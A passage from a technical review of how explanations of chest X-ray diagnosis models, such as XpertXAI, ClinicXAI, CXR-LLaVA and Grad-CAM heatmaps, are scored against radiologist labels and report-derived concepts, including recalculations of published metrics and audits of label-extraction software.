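Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) restate the objection in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, calling a comparison with ground truth incorrect when the network does not rely on that ground truth. Their benchmark scores agreement with the known pattern separately from faithfulness, and also measures stability and fairness. Agreement is the overlap between the explanation and the pattern. If several patterns would justify the same answer, as when either of two chemical groups makes a molecule mutagenic, the explanation is scored against the pattern it matches best. To measure faithfulness, the software keeps only the parts of the graph that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the network's output changes.

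Faber and colleagues are also wary of tests that delete parts of the input. If a network answers yes whenever pattern A or pattern B is present, and a graph contains both, deleting either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so the deleted pattern looks irrelevant. Tree B would behave this way if its second question were about "mass" instead of "nodule". Setting either "effusion" or "mass" alone to 0 would leave the diagnosis at suspected cancer, and only setting both to 0 would change it. Deletion can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the output for such inputs may mean little.

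For these reasons, Faber and colleagues still recommend comparing explanations with ground truth, using artificial data built to avoid the pitfalls. They made three such datasets, and no explanation method they tried did well on all of them.

In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) showed on real chest X-rays how much the score depends on the model. They trained a network on CheXpert and compared its Grad-CAM heatmaps with outlines expert radiologists had drawn around each abnormality. They then trained the network further in two ways, once to move the heatmaps into the outlines and once to move them out. The hit rate is the share of images on which the heatmap's peak falls inside the outline. Accuracy is the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

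| Network | Atelectasis: accuracy | Atelectasis: hit rate | Enlarged cardiomediastinum: accuracy | Enlarged cardiomediastinum: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Trained towards the outlines | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Trained away from the outlines | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Every heatmap came from Grad-CAM, so a hit rate of 0.11 or 0.58 reflects both the model and the explanation method. Baniecki and colleagues did not establish which heatmaps were faithful. The extra training acted directly on the heatmaps, so the fivefold rise in agreement with the radiologists for atelectasis may have come from moving the highlighted regions without changing what the network relied on.

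### When comparison with ground truth works

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, defend comparing explanations with ground truth for a restricted task. They generated 10,000 images of coloured shapes on a plain grey surface, and questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. For 39,761 of the questions, one object contains everything needed for the answer. A heatmap for a correct answer should therefore fall mainly on that object, and the score is the share of the heatmap that falls on it.

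This works because the researchers controlled what the network could use. The background is the same in every image, so it carries no information, and the objects often touch or overlap, which makes it harder to recognise a shape from the empty space around it. For another 100,000 questions about counting or comparing objects, Arras and colleagues found no single way to define the relevant objects, so they made several reference answers for each question.

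They also warn that the same comparison can mislead on real photographs, where a network may use the surroundings. Earlier researchers had found classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and others that reported sheep in an empty green landscape. A chest X-ray can likewise contain drains, wires, printed markers and traces of the scanner, any of which may predict the diagnosis.

*The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) scores explanations by how well they recover the rule that produced the training labels. This assumes that the model has learned that rule, which the researchers say can be checked after training. For an X-ray model, the corresponding assumption would be that it diagnoses cancer from masses and nodules as a radiologist would. High accuracy would not confirm this, because a model that relied on a shortcut might be equally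 accurate on the same data. Someone would have to test what the model uses, and that test would already provide much of the answer that comparing explanations with the labels was supposed to give.

### What labels can add for a concept bottleneck model

The argument for labels is stronger with concept bottleneck models, because they compute the diagnosis only from the concept scores. A developer can inspect the diagnosis predictor to see which scores mattered. Kumar and Ahuja write that merging the explanation and the model in this way removes the need for faithfulness checks, but Jacovi and Goldberg would hold such a model to the same tests as any other.

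The disagreement is easier to settle if we split "the model diagnosed cancer because of a mass" into two claims: that the diagnosis depended on a particular number inside the model, and that this number measures whether the image shows a mass. The model's structure makes the first claim easy to check, provided that the displayed explanation reflects how the diagnosis predictor used the scores and doesn't just list the highest ones. The structure does not guarantee the second claim, because "mass" is only the name the developers gave the number.

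Labels do bear on the second claim. If the score is high for thousands of patients with masses and low for thousands without, the name probably fits, so labels about patients can provide evidence about the model. That evidence would be weak if most of the patients with masses had been imaged on one scanner, because a score that responded to the scanner would also match the labels. The useful X-rays are those in which the finding appears without the features that usually accompany it, such as a mass imaged on an unfamiliar scanner or a pneumothorax without a drain. Even a score that matches its label well may carry leakage, which is extra information that influences the diagnosis but is attributed to the concept.

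### Agreement as indirect evidence

A looser argument applies to models of any design. If a model's diagnoses are accurate and the findings it cites are usually present, sound reasoning may seem more likely than repeated luck. The strength of this evidence depends on how often an unfaithful explanation would also cite findings that are present.

Suppose that half of a system's explanations are faithful and that 90% of the faithful ones match the labels. A match then raises the probability that an explanation is faithful from 50% to 82% if 20% of the unfaithful ones also match, but only to 53% if 80% of them do.

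Medical systems may often be closer to the second case. When a concept predictor is very accurate, almost every concept with a high score appears in the image, whether or not the diagnosis depended on it. Improving the concept predictor can therefore raise the agreement score while making each match less informative about what the model used. Training a language model to write like a radiologist can have the same effect.

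Two studies outside medical imaging found that agreement and faithfulness tend to rise together. One of them, *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022), used three graph datasets with known ground truth to test whether the parts named by an explanation were necessary and sufficient for the network's answer. The results of these tests correlated strongly with how well the explanations matched the ground truth. This is encouraging for datasets with a known pattern that the network can learn, but it leaves open what happens when the network can get the answer more easily from a drain or a scanner.

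The other study, *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), examined language models' written explanations. GPT-4o was given reference explanations and rated how plausible the models' explanations were. These ratings correlated positively with a causal measure of faithfulness, but the researchers urge caution because the sample was small. Larger models also tended to give better explanations, so the correlation may partly reflect general ability. It does not establish that the more plausible of two explanations from the same model is more faithful.

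### Why correct concepts matter anyway

Clinicians have a good reason to want correct concepts regardless of how the model reached its prediction. A doctor who reads "mass" will look for a mass and may order a CT scan, so a false "mass" can waste the patient's time and cause worry even if it perfectly describes the model's reasoning. This reason does not depend on how the model works, so it justifies measuring correctness and reporting it as correctness, but it cannot support a claim about faithfulness.

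*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that faithfulness to the model is not enough for most of the purposes people want explanations to serve. It gives the example of a radiologist reading mammograms, who would probably trust an AI's cancer diagnosis if told that it was based on tissue the radiologist also considers cancerous. If the explanation pointed to something unrelated to cancer, people might dismiss the model as wrong. The paper shows that dismissing the model can be a mistake, because a sound model may need information that has nothing to do with the disease.

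They call such information a suppressor variable, and lighting is one of their examples for images. In a simplified X-ray example with the same arithmetic as one of their cases, the whiteness of a patch is the true opacity of the lung minus the exposure, since a stronger exposure makes the film darker. If the opacity is 5 and the exposure is 2, the whiteness is 3, and the best model adds the exposure back to get 5. Exposure has the same weight as whiteness in this model, although exposure alone gives no information about the patient's lung. An explanation that listed "exposure" would score badly against any set of clinical labels, even though the model uses exposure correctly.

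The example also shows that whether a model "used" exposure depends on the test. If the radiographer raises the exposure from 2 to 4, the whiteness falls to 1 and the output is still 1 + 4 = 5, so the model does not depend on exposure by this test. If a developer changes only the exposure value inside the model from 2 to 4, the output becomes 3 + 4 = 7, so the model does depend on it. Haufe and colleagues conclude that researchers must specify what an explanation is for and judge it against both the model and the process that produced the data. They propose testing explanations on data for which the right explanation is known. Perfect concept labels would supply only part of that knowledge, because they record that the lung is opaque but not how the exposure affected the image.

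## Studies that score explanations against report concepts

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan scored the explanations of ClinicXAI and XpertXAI against concepts that their software found in radiologists' reports. A radiologist chose the concept vocabulary for each model, but neither paper describes checking the individual labels. The high scores support the claim that the explanations usually match findings a radiologist wrote down, but they are much weaker evidence about what the models used to reach a diagnosis.

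### How the top-K score works

For ClinicXAI, the researchers used a top-K score: the share of the report's concepts that appear among the K concepts the model scores highest. Let *Cᵢ* be the set of concepts found in report *i*, and *T*(*xᵢ*, K) the K highest-scoring concepts for the X-ray that came with it. Averaged over *N* X-rays, the score is

*S*(K) = (1/*N*) Σ |*T*(*xᵢ*, K) ∩ *Cᵢ*| / |*Cᵢ*|,

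where the vertical bars count the concepts in a set. The diagnosis predictor does not appear in the formula, and neither does the diagnosis.

In one example from the ClinicXAI paper, the report for a cancerous X-ray contained "mass" and "lung cancer". Both were among the model's three highest-scoring concepts, but "hilar mass", which the report did not contain, came second. The top-1 and top-2 scores for this X-ray are therefore both 50%, and the top-3 score is 100%.

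The full dataset had 2,374 X-rays, half labelled cancerous and half healthy. The last column below shows the average score a random ranking would get, which is K divided by the number of concepts.

| Version of ClinicXAI | K | Score | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 concepts | 1 | 27.3% | 3.6% |
| 28 concepts | 5 | 74.9% | 17.9% |
| 28 concepts | 10 | 88.1% | 35.7% |
| 6 groups | 1 | 97.1% | 16.7% |

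The goal was a high score from the first concept or the first few, because a list of ten is not much use as an explanation. The six-group model achieved this, but the 28-concept model did not.

### Why fewer concepts gave a higher score

Some of the improvement comes from having fewer concepts to match. In the worked example, "mass" and "lung cancer" both belong to the group "Mass", so after grouping the report contains one concept instead of two. The model's first choice was one of those two phrases, so the same ranking from the unchanged model now scores 100% at K = 1.

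Some of the gain is probably real. Rafferty and colleagues attribute it to removing near duplicates and rare concepts, and a concept predictor does learn better from six common labels than from 28 mostly rare ones. They could separate this improvement from the effect of scoring on fewer labels by grouping the old model's 28 concept scores into the six labels and evaluating them again.

The 97.1% is also hard to reconcile with the definition. If a report contains two groups, the single top concept can capture at most half of them, so an average of 97.1% is possible only if at most about 6% of the reports contain two or more groups. That would be surprisingly few, because a report on a lung mass often describes the heart as normal, and "normal" is one of the phrases for "Unremarkable". The software may have handled such sentences better than a literal search would, or the researchers may have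 used an easier test, counting a success whenever the top concept appeared anywhere in the report's list.

The 28-concept model did much better at diagnosis than at identifying concepts. Its best version had a diagnostic F1 score of 0.757, close to the 0.780 of InceptionV3, an ordinary image network that predicts the diagnosis directly. (F1 combines precision, the share of positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases found.) So the diagnosis predictor could work well even though the top concept was usually not the one in the report. For example, ranking "hilar mass" first when the report says "mass" would count as a concept error, but "hilar mass" points to cancer just as well.

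### CXR-LLaVA and the wording of the question

CXR-LLaVA has no list of concepts to rank, so the researchers ran their phrase search on the reports it generated and counted the concepts that also appeared in the radiologists' reports. It scored 72.6% on the full dataset and 48.3% on the cancer reports alone.

If every report counted equally, those two figures imply that CXR-LLaVA scored about 97% on the healthy half, so much of its overall score came from correctly identifying healthy chests. Under the same assumption, ClinicXAI has a large lead on the cancer reports, because even with a perfect score on the healthy half, it would need at least 94% on the cancerous half to reach its overall 97.1%. CXR-LLaVA did reasonably well with masses but missed other signs, such as an irregular hilum.

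The researchers also varied the question they put to CXR-LLaVA. When asked whether any features of a healthy X-ray indicated lung cancer, it answered that there were none. When asked *which* features indicated lung cancer, it described a mass at the top of the right lung in one answer, and cited surgical clips and a Port-A-Cath (a device implanted under the skin for giving drugs) in another. The second question assumed that cancer was present, so the reasons in these answers depended at least partly on the wording. This small experiment is more informative about faithfulness than the 72.6%, because the researchers changed the model's input and saw the explanation change.

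### XpertXAI's score and its arithmetic

Rafferty and colleagues tested XpertXAI on 3,590 X-rays and reports held back from training. They compared it with CXR-LLaVA and with XCBs, a concept bottleneck model that learns its own concepts from reports without an expert's list. Precision is the share of the concepts in an explanation that also appear in the report, and recall is the share of the report's concepts that appear in the explanation. F1 is normally the harmonic mean of the two, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and the last column gives this value, calculated from the published precision and recall.

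| System | What counts as its explanation | Precision | Recall | Published F1 | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XpertXAI | Two highest-scoring concepts | 0.772 | 0.882 | 0.842 | 0.823 |
| XCBs | Five concepts with the largest scores, positive or negative | 0.588 | 0.854 | 0.799 | 0.696 |
| CXR-LLaVA | All listed concepts in its written report | 0.713 | 0.418 | 0.658 | 0.527 |

All three published F1 values are higher than the harmonic mean of the published average precision and recall. Calculating F1 for each concept and then taking the mean is a common cause of such gaps, but it can't explain these. The harmonic mean is a concave function, so the mean of the per-concept F1 scores cannot exceed the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The published values could still be right if the researchers weighted the concepts differently for F1 than for precision and recall,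 for instance by giving common concepts more weight.

Using the harmonic means instead would not change the ranking, but it would widen XpertXAI's lead over XCBs from 0.04 to 0.13.

The published diagnosis results contain a similar oddity. Rafferty and colleagues report a precision of 0.555, a recall of 0.731 and an F1 of 0.740 for InceptionV3. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it cannot be higher than both, and these values give 0.631. XpertXAI's best version has an F1 of 0.866, which is higher than both the reported and recalculated scores.

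The number of concepts in an explanation also affects the comparison. If the report for a healthy X-ray contains only "Unremarkable", a system that must name two concepts can have a precision of at most 50%, and one that must name five can reach only 20%. XCBs' low precision, which the researchers read as a high rate of false positives, partly results from scoring five concepts instead of two, which also helps recall.

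It is also unclear how the researchers counted those five. If they counted every displayed concept and pooled the results over all reports, XpertXAI's figures would imply about 1.8 reference concepts per report and XCBs' about 3.4, even though the reports were the same for both systems. Perhaps the researchers ignored XCBs' concepts that were not on the radiologist's list, or averaged in some other way.

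### Two figures for ClinicXAI

The XpertXAI paper reports a concept accuracy of 100% and a diagnosis F1 of 0.891 for ClinicXAI, while the 2024 text of the ClinicXAI paper reports 97.1% and 0.942. The XpertXAI paper cites a March 2025 revision of the ClinicXAI paper, which may be the source of both its figures. Neither figure appears in the abstract of that revision, which Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2024) retitled *Leveraging Expert Input for Robust and Explainable AI-Assisted Lung Cancer Detection*.

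A concept accuracy of 100% means little unless K is also given, because any model with six concepts scores 100% at K = 6, when the explanation lists all six. This also makes it hard to interpret the XpertXAI paper's remark that covering more diseases slightly reduced concept performance. The paper compares the 100% accuracy with XpertXAI's F1 of 0.842, which is a different measure on a different list of concepts.

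In the revision, Rafferty and colleagues also tested the robustness of ClinicXAI and InceptionV3 to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a model fail, and found ClinicXAI much more resilient. This tests the model itself and does not depend on the concept labels. But it measures stability, and a model can be stable while relying on the wrong feature.

### Three diagnosis predictors with one explanation

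XpertXAI's explanation consists of the two concepts with the highest scores, regardless of which concepts the diagnosis predictor used. Its F1 therefore measures how well the concept predictor reproduces the report labels.

Rafferty and colleagues trained the two stages separately and tried three kinds of diagnosis predictor on the same concepts. A decision tree had an F1 of 0.866 for diagnosis, a support vector machine (which separates the classes with a boundary) had 0.782, and a small neural network had 0.688. They published a concept score only for the version with the tree, but the other two would have the same score because the explanation is complete before the diagnosis predictor runs. If the tree diagnosed cancer and the neural network diagnosed pneumonia on the same X-ray, both systems would give the same two concepts as their reasons.

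As with trees A and B, agreement with the reports cannot distinguish the three predictors, although their diagnoses differ considerably in accuracy.

A tree does not necessarily use the concept that the user sees. According to the ClinicXAI paper, one explanation shows the user that the X-ray was labelled cancerous due to a mass, with over 99% certainty. The researchers trained that tree on concept labels of 0 or 1, and such a tree normally checks only whether a score is above 0.5. A score of 99% for "Mass" would then have the same effect as 51%.

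The decision tree also does not have to test for masses. ClinicXAI chooses between only two diagnoses, so a single split on the "Unremarkable" score might separate most of the cases, with scores above 0.5 classed as healthy and scores below it as cancerous. That tree would diagnose cancer from the absence of "Unremarkable", while the system displayed "Mass" and got full marks for it. The top-K display cannot report an absence as a reason. The XpertXAI paper does not print its tree, but a list of the tree's splits would show whether this happens.

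An accurate explanation can even lower the top-2 score. In the invented cancer model from the first section, "mass" and "enlarged heart" were the two highest-scoring concepts, but "enlarged heart" had a weight of 0. If the radiologist's report mentions the mass and the enlarged heart but not the hilum, both concepts match the report and the top-2 score is 100%. If the developers instead displayed the two concepts that contributed most to the diagnosis, as XpertCausal does, the explanation would be "mass" and "irregular hilum", and the top-2 score would fall to 50%.

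In the XpertXAI paper, Rafferty and colleagues mostly argue that concepts chosen by an expert make explanations more clinically relevant and closer to a radiologist's reasoning, which is a more modest claim than faithfulness. The scores support the claim about relevance, since a recall of 0.882 means that XpertXAI's two concepts cover most of what the software found in the report. A doctor could reasonably prefer such an explanation to a coloured patch over clear lung.

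They go further in a few phrases, calling the concept layer "fully transparent" and describing it as a source of insight into the decision. This describes the layer fairly, because anyone with access to the model can read all 17 scores and follow them through the tree. But the explanation shows only two of the scores and none of the tree.

### Training and scoring on the same labels

XpertXAI was trained on about 28,700 X-rays, with labels produced by the same phrase list and software as the test answers. The other two models were trained without those labels. XCBs used the same collection of images and reports but had to find its own concepts, and CXR-LLaVA was trained to write prose. If CXR-LLaVA describes a full hilum in words that aren't on the radiologist's list, the search doesn't count the description as correct.

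This comparison cannot isolate the benefit of expert input, because XpertXAI was trained on the reference vocabulary and the other two systems were not. Rafferty and colleagues nonetheless take it as evidence for that benefit. A model trained on 17 concepts chosen by a computer would presumably also predict those concepts better than models that were not trained on them. Testing XpertXAI on the kind of labels it learned from was not improper, since developers normally do this and the test X-rays were new to the model. CXR-LLaVA may also have had an advantage, because its training data included MIMIC-CXR and so may have included some of the test images.

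Errors in the labels could add to XpertXAI's advantage. If the search marked "Unremarkable" whenever a report called the heart normal, XpertXAI could learn to name "Unremarkable" on X-rays with a mass and a normal heart. The test labels would contain the same error, so this answer would be scored as correct. Scoring all three systems against a radiologist's own annotations of the test images would remove this problem.

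The evaluation also lacks a useful baseline, a table that gives each diagnosis a fixed explanation, such as "Unremarkable" for healthy, "Enlarged Heart" for cardiomegaly, and "Effusion" and "Fluid" for pleural effusion. XpertXAI's vocabulary has only one concept each for healthy and cardiomegaly, so the table would almost always be right on those two when the diagnosis agreed with the report. It would work equally well with InceptionV3, which has no internal concepts. If the table scored close to 0.82, an explanation could achieve most of XpertXAI's score without using any information from inside the model. A far lower score would mean that the concept predictor at least detects findings that can't be inferred from the diagnosis alone.

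### "Lung Lesion" as lung cancer

The most important diagnosis in both papers is less certain than its name suggests. Rafferty and colleagues list XpertXAI's label as "Lung Cancer (Lung Lesion)", but the dataset calls it only "Lung Lesion". A lung lesion may be a tumour or a harmless scar from an old infection, and often only a CT scan or a biopsy can distinguish the two. MIMIC-CXR's labels come from the text of X-ray reports and are not confirmed by biopsy.

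Renaming the label makes the explanations seem more informative than they are. "Lung cancer, because of a nodule" sounds like a medical inference, but the original label was "lung lesion", and a nodule is a kind of lung lesion, so the explanation nearly restates the label. A model could match every label without being able to tell a cancerous nodule from a harmless one.

### Heatmaps against radiologists' boxes

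LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM produce heatmaps, which contain no concepts, so Rafferty and colleagues needed a different reference for them. They used 921 X-rays from VinDr-CXR, on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the abnormalities. The radiologists worked from the images, so this reference doesn't depend on any report. The X-rays covered all of XpertXAI's target conditions except pneumonia.

If *B* is the set of pixels inside the boxes and *H*(*n*) the *n*% of pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, the score is

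coverage(*n*) = |*B* ∩ *H*(*n*)| / |*B*|.

If a heatmap ranked the pixels at random, its top *n*% would cover an average of *n*% of the box. The maximum coverage depends on the size of the box. An enlarged heart might fill 15% of an image, so the top 5% of pixels could cover at most a third of its box. A small nodule could fill much less than 5% of the image, so the same number of pixels could cover its whole box. An average over both kinds of finding is hard to interpret without the maximum for each.

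Rafferty and colleagues found that all three methods often missed the boxes. They treat this as a failure of the explanations, but it may equally have been a failure of the network. They had trained InceptionV3 on MIMIC-CXR, so it may have performed worse on X-rays from another collection. If the network relied on a marker or a tube, a faithful heatmap would fall outside the box. Baniecki and colleagues' retrained networks show how much such scores can depend on the network.

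They also compared the three methods with one another on the MIMIC-CXR test images and found little overlap between the pixels that each ranked highest. This comparison needs no labels, and its result is more worrying for heatmaps. All three methods were applied to the same network, so the low overlap cannot be explained by the network relying on the wrong part of the image. Either some of the heatmaps misrepresent what the network relied on, or the methods measure different kinds of reliance, in which case users would need to know which kind each one shows.

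Neither test included XpertXAI, because its explanations do not identify a location in the image. Its concept score therefore cannot be compared with the heatmaps' coverage, and the claim that XpertXAI explains better than LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM depends on one radiologist's ratings of 60 X-rays.

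## Audits of concept labels against the report text

A concept label that misstates what the report says is an extraction error, whether or not the radiologist read the image correctly.

### How software misreads a report

Many extraction errors come from four features of the way radiologists write:

| Feature | Example | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" | Pneumonia: yes |
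| Hedging | "An effusion cannot be excluded" | Effusion: yes, as if certain |
| Comparison with an earlier film | "No interval change", when the earlier film showed a mass | Unremarkable: yes |
| Reason for the scan | "Here to evaluate for pneumonia" | Pneumonia: yes |

The negation and the reason for the scan come from two MIMIC-CXR reports reprinted in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025). Both are labeled positive for pneumonia in the dataset, although the radiologist found no sign of it.

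Rafferty and Rajan recommend a separate class for hedged findings. CheXpert has one, but ChestX-ray14, another large public collection, often reduces hedged findings to yes or no.

### XpertXAI's extractor and the CheXpert labeller

The CheXpert labeller, which produced the labels for both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, has rules for negation and uncertainty, according to *A Disease Labeler for Chinese Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2024).

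Rafferty and colleagues claim that XpertXAI's extractor handles negation better. Supporting that claim requires a hand-checked accuracy figure for both programs, and the XpertXAI paper gives none for its extractor.

The same researchers, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), explain their rules more fully in *CoRPA*, a paper on attacking X-ray models with altered concepts. They first drop every sentence that starts with a phrase such as "no" or "there is no", or that contains a misleading term such as "nipple shadow" or "evaluate". They also cut whatever follows words such as "without". They then search the remaining text for phrases. For some phrases, the words or their synonyms can appear anywhere in the sentence.

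These rules would handle both pneumonia examples in the table correctly. But a strict application would cause other errors, as these invented sentences show:

| Sentence | What the rules do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "No pneumothorax, but a new right effusion." | Drop the whole sentence because it starts with "no" | The effusion is missing |
| "The right hilum is normal and the heart is enlarged." | Find both words of the phrase "hilus enlarged" | Irregular Hilum is wrongly positive |
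| "No acute process." | Drop the sentence, although this phrase is on the list for "Unremarkable" | The sign of health is missing |

The software may contain exceptions that the paper leaves out. But it has no class for uncertain findings, so it may do worse than the CheXpert labeller on hedged reports even if it does better on negation.

*CoRPA* gives one report as evidence that its rules label better than the CheXpert labeller. The CheXpert labeller marked pneumonia because of phrases that the radiologist had negated, while CoRPA's rules found "hilar adenopathy" (enlarged lymph nodes at the root of the lung) and labelled the report as cancer. The example shows that the CheXpert labeller can get negation wrong, but one report is not enough to establish which program makes fewer errors overall.

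### BRAX: a check of 1,000 reports

Reis, de Paiva and colleagues (2022), in *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, adapted the CheXpert labeller to Portuguese. They added NegEx, a program that looks for words signalling negation or doubt, and three radiologists revised its translated word list. Two board-certified radiologists then reviewed 1,000 randomly selected reports and corrected any wrong labels. The table gives the adapted labeller's F1 scores for detecting that a report mentions a finding, negates it, or expresses uncertainty about it.

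| Finding | Mention | Negation | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.907 |
| Lung opacity | 0.933 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.925 | 0.992 | 0.308 |
| Fracture | 0.850 | 0.400 | 0.000 |
| No Finding | 0.821 | n/a | n/a |
| Lung lesion | 0.795 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| Pneumonia | 0.762 | n/a | 0.800 |

Negation detection was almost perfect for cardiomegaly and pleural effusion. Brazilian radiologists rule out both so routinely that most images in the collection have a negative label for each. These results suggest that rules derived from the CheXpert labeller can handle ordinary negation well. Some of the other scores depend on very few reports. Pneumothorax appears in only about 0.5% of BRAX images, so its perfect scores are probably based on about five positive reports.

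The uncertainty scores are also hard to apply to the published dataset. For cardiomegaly, a recall of 0.975 requires at least 40 uncertain cases among the 1,000 reports. But Reis and colleagues list no uncertain cardiomegaly labels among the 40,967 released images. They may have converted those labels before release.

Precision for lung lesion was 0.738, so about a quarter of the mentions the program detected were wrong. This matters most for explanations that cite a mass or nodule. Precision for No Finding was only 0.700. The program assigns this label when it detects nothing else, except possibly a medical device, so if it misses the only abnormality in a report, the patient looks healthy.

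### Checks of language-model labellers

The model GPT-OSS-120B filled in RadPRISM's form, and three radiology residents corrected its entries for 200 reports. Measured against those corrections, the model had a median F1 of 0.89, with scores for individual fields ranging from 0.71 to 0.99. Most of the reports were randomly sampled, but Drexel and colleagues added some to cover rare findings.

They also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.953 for yes/no fields and 0.863 for fields with four values. Alpha is

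α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement among readers and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance. It measures how closely the residents agreed with one another, so 0.953 does not mean that 95% of the labels were correct. Because they all corrected the same model answers, a mistake that all three overlooked would raise both alpha and the model's F1.

The model's errors clustered in fields where the residents disagreed. For pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), the similarity between the passages that different residents selected fell to 0.36 on a scale where 1 means identical. Drexel and colleagues attribute much of the apparent extraction error to ambiguous reports, though they acknowledge that stricter definitions in the form would help. Their explanation is plausible, but vague definitions could produce the same pattern.

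Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) tested CheXbert, an older labeller, while developing software that checks whether a report supports an AI-written statement (*Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*). CheXbert is a small language model whose developers combined existing labellers with expert annotations. Two board-certified radiologists independently read 150 findings in reports, and about 140 remained for the comparison with CheXbert after exclusions.

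| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| CheXbert and the first radiologist | 96.4% | 0.927 |
| CheXbert and the second radiologist | 95.7% | 0.910 |
| The two radiologists | 97.7% | 0.952 |

Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here chance alone would produce agreement on about half the findings, so 96.4% becomes 0.927.

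CheXbert did almost as well as a second radiologist, but the task was easy. It covered seven findings, excluding masses, nodules and pneumonia, and counted any unmentioned finding as absent. When the researchers used CheXbert to decide whether reports supported statements by AI report generators, its decisions matched each radiologist's only 81% of the time.

CheXbert agreed more closely with the CheXpert labeller than with people. Kappa between the two programs ranged from 0.920 to 0.995 across findings. Kappa between CheXbert and topics that people had assigned by hand to reports in Open-I, a public collection, ranged from 0.402 to 0.892. The two programs may share mistakes, since CheXbert's developers drew on earlier labellers. Some of the gap may instead come from CheXbert reading only the Impression sections.

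People also disagree about what a report means, especially when the list of labels is long. In *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports* (Li, Pehrson et al., 2023), six people labeled 200 reports from a Copenhagen hospital without seeing the images. They chose from 63 labels for positive findings and 62 for negative ones. The researchers compared their choices with the consensus of three board-certified radiologists, using a correlation on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.77 for positive findings and from 0.64 to 0.92 for negative ones. A radiologist with six years of experience did best, and on positive findings a senior medical student tied with a radiologist who had two years of experience.

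### Rafferty and Rajan's audit of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert

Rafferty and Rajan found far more errors. They selected 120 images from each of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels. Two board-certified radiologists accepted or rejected each image's label and proposed a replacement when they rejected it. The table shows the share of labels that each radiologist (R1 and R2) accepted.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR: R1 | MIMIC-CXR: R2 | CheXpert: R1 | CheXpert: R2 |
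|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 85% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| Lung Cancer | 15% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Cardiomegaly | 80% | 95% | 50% | 65% |
| Pleural Effusion | 55% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% | 40% | 20% | 40% |

For images with at least one rejection, the researchers then checked whether the original report supported the radiologist's replacement or the dataset's label.

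| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Labels rejected by R1 | 58 | 61 |
| Labels rejected by R2 | 49 | 60 |
| Images with at least one rejection | 71 | 70 |
| Report supports a radiologist's label | 61 | 64 |
| Report supports the dataset's label | 8 | 5 |
| Report supports neither | 5 | 1 |

The last three MIMIC-CXR figures add up to 74, although only 71 images had a rejection. A few images may have been counted twice because the radiologists proposed different replacements. The share supporting the radiologists is 82% if the total is 74, and 86% if 61 of the 71 images supported them. The CheXpert figures add up correctly and give a share of 91%.

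The published numbers of images on which only one radiologist rejected the label, 24 for MIMIC-CXR and 23 for CheXpert, are also inconsistent with the other totals, which imply 35 and 19. The MIMIC-CXR number cannot be 24 because there were 107 rejections in total, and each image that both radiologists rejected accounts for two of them, which leaves an odd number. For CheXpert, the shares for individual labels imply 62 rejections by R1 instead of 61. These errors make the exact counts unreliable, but the reports still supported the radiologists in most disputed cases.

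The audit found that the report supported a different label for about half of the sampled images. This does not mean that half the labels in either collection are wrong, because the sample contained equal numbers of each label, while No Finding is much more common than Lung Cancer. Weighting the acceptance rates by how often each label appears in the researchers' MIMIC-CXR dataset raises the overall rates from 52% and 59% to 69% and 73%.

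Some "Lung Cancer" labels may also have been rejected because the researchers had renamed "Lung Lesion" to "Lung Cancer", which would make a program's correct label for a harmless lesion look wrong.

Even with these allowances, Rafferty and Rajan's results are hard to reconcile with those of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues. In the latter study, CheXbert's labels closely matched those of radiologists reading the reports and those of the CheXpert labeller, including on pneumothorax, a label that Rafferty and Rajan's radiologists mostly rejected. Uncertain findings may explain part of the difference. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues excluded findings that CheXbert marked as uncertain, while Rafferty and Rajan do not say how they handled them. If they counted uncertain findings as positive, many hedged reports would have entered their sample as definite cases.

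It is also unclear which method produced the MIMIC-CXR labels in the audit. Rafferty and Rajan attribute them to the CheXpert labeller. But their dataset has exactly the same number of X-rays in each of its six classes as the dataset in *CoRPA*, including 1,429 for cancer and 7,428 for pleural effusion. *CoRPA* says its labels came from the researchers' own rules, because they considered the CheXpert labeller unreliable. Two different methods would be very unlikely to produce six identical totals, so one description is probably wrong.

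The audit seems to have used the CheXpert labeller, because the reprinted pneumonia reports include sentences beginning with "No", which the researchers' own rules would have dropped. If the labels instead came from those rules, the audit would be evidence against the kind of extractor that XpertXAI uses.

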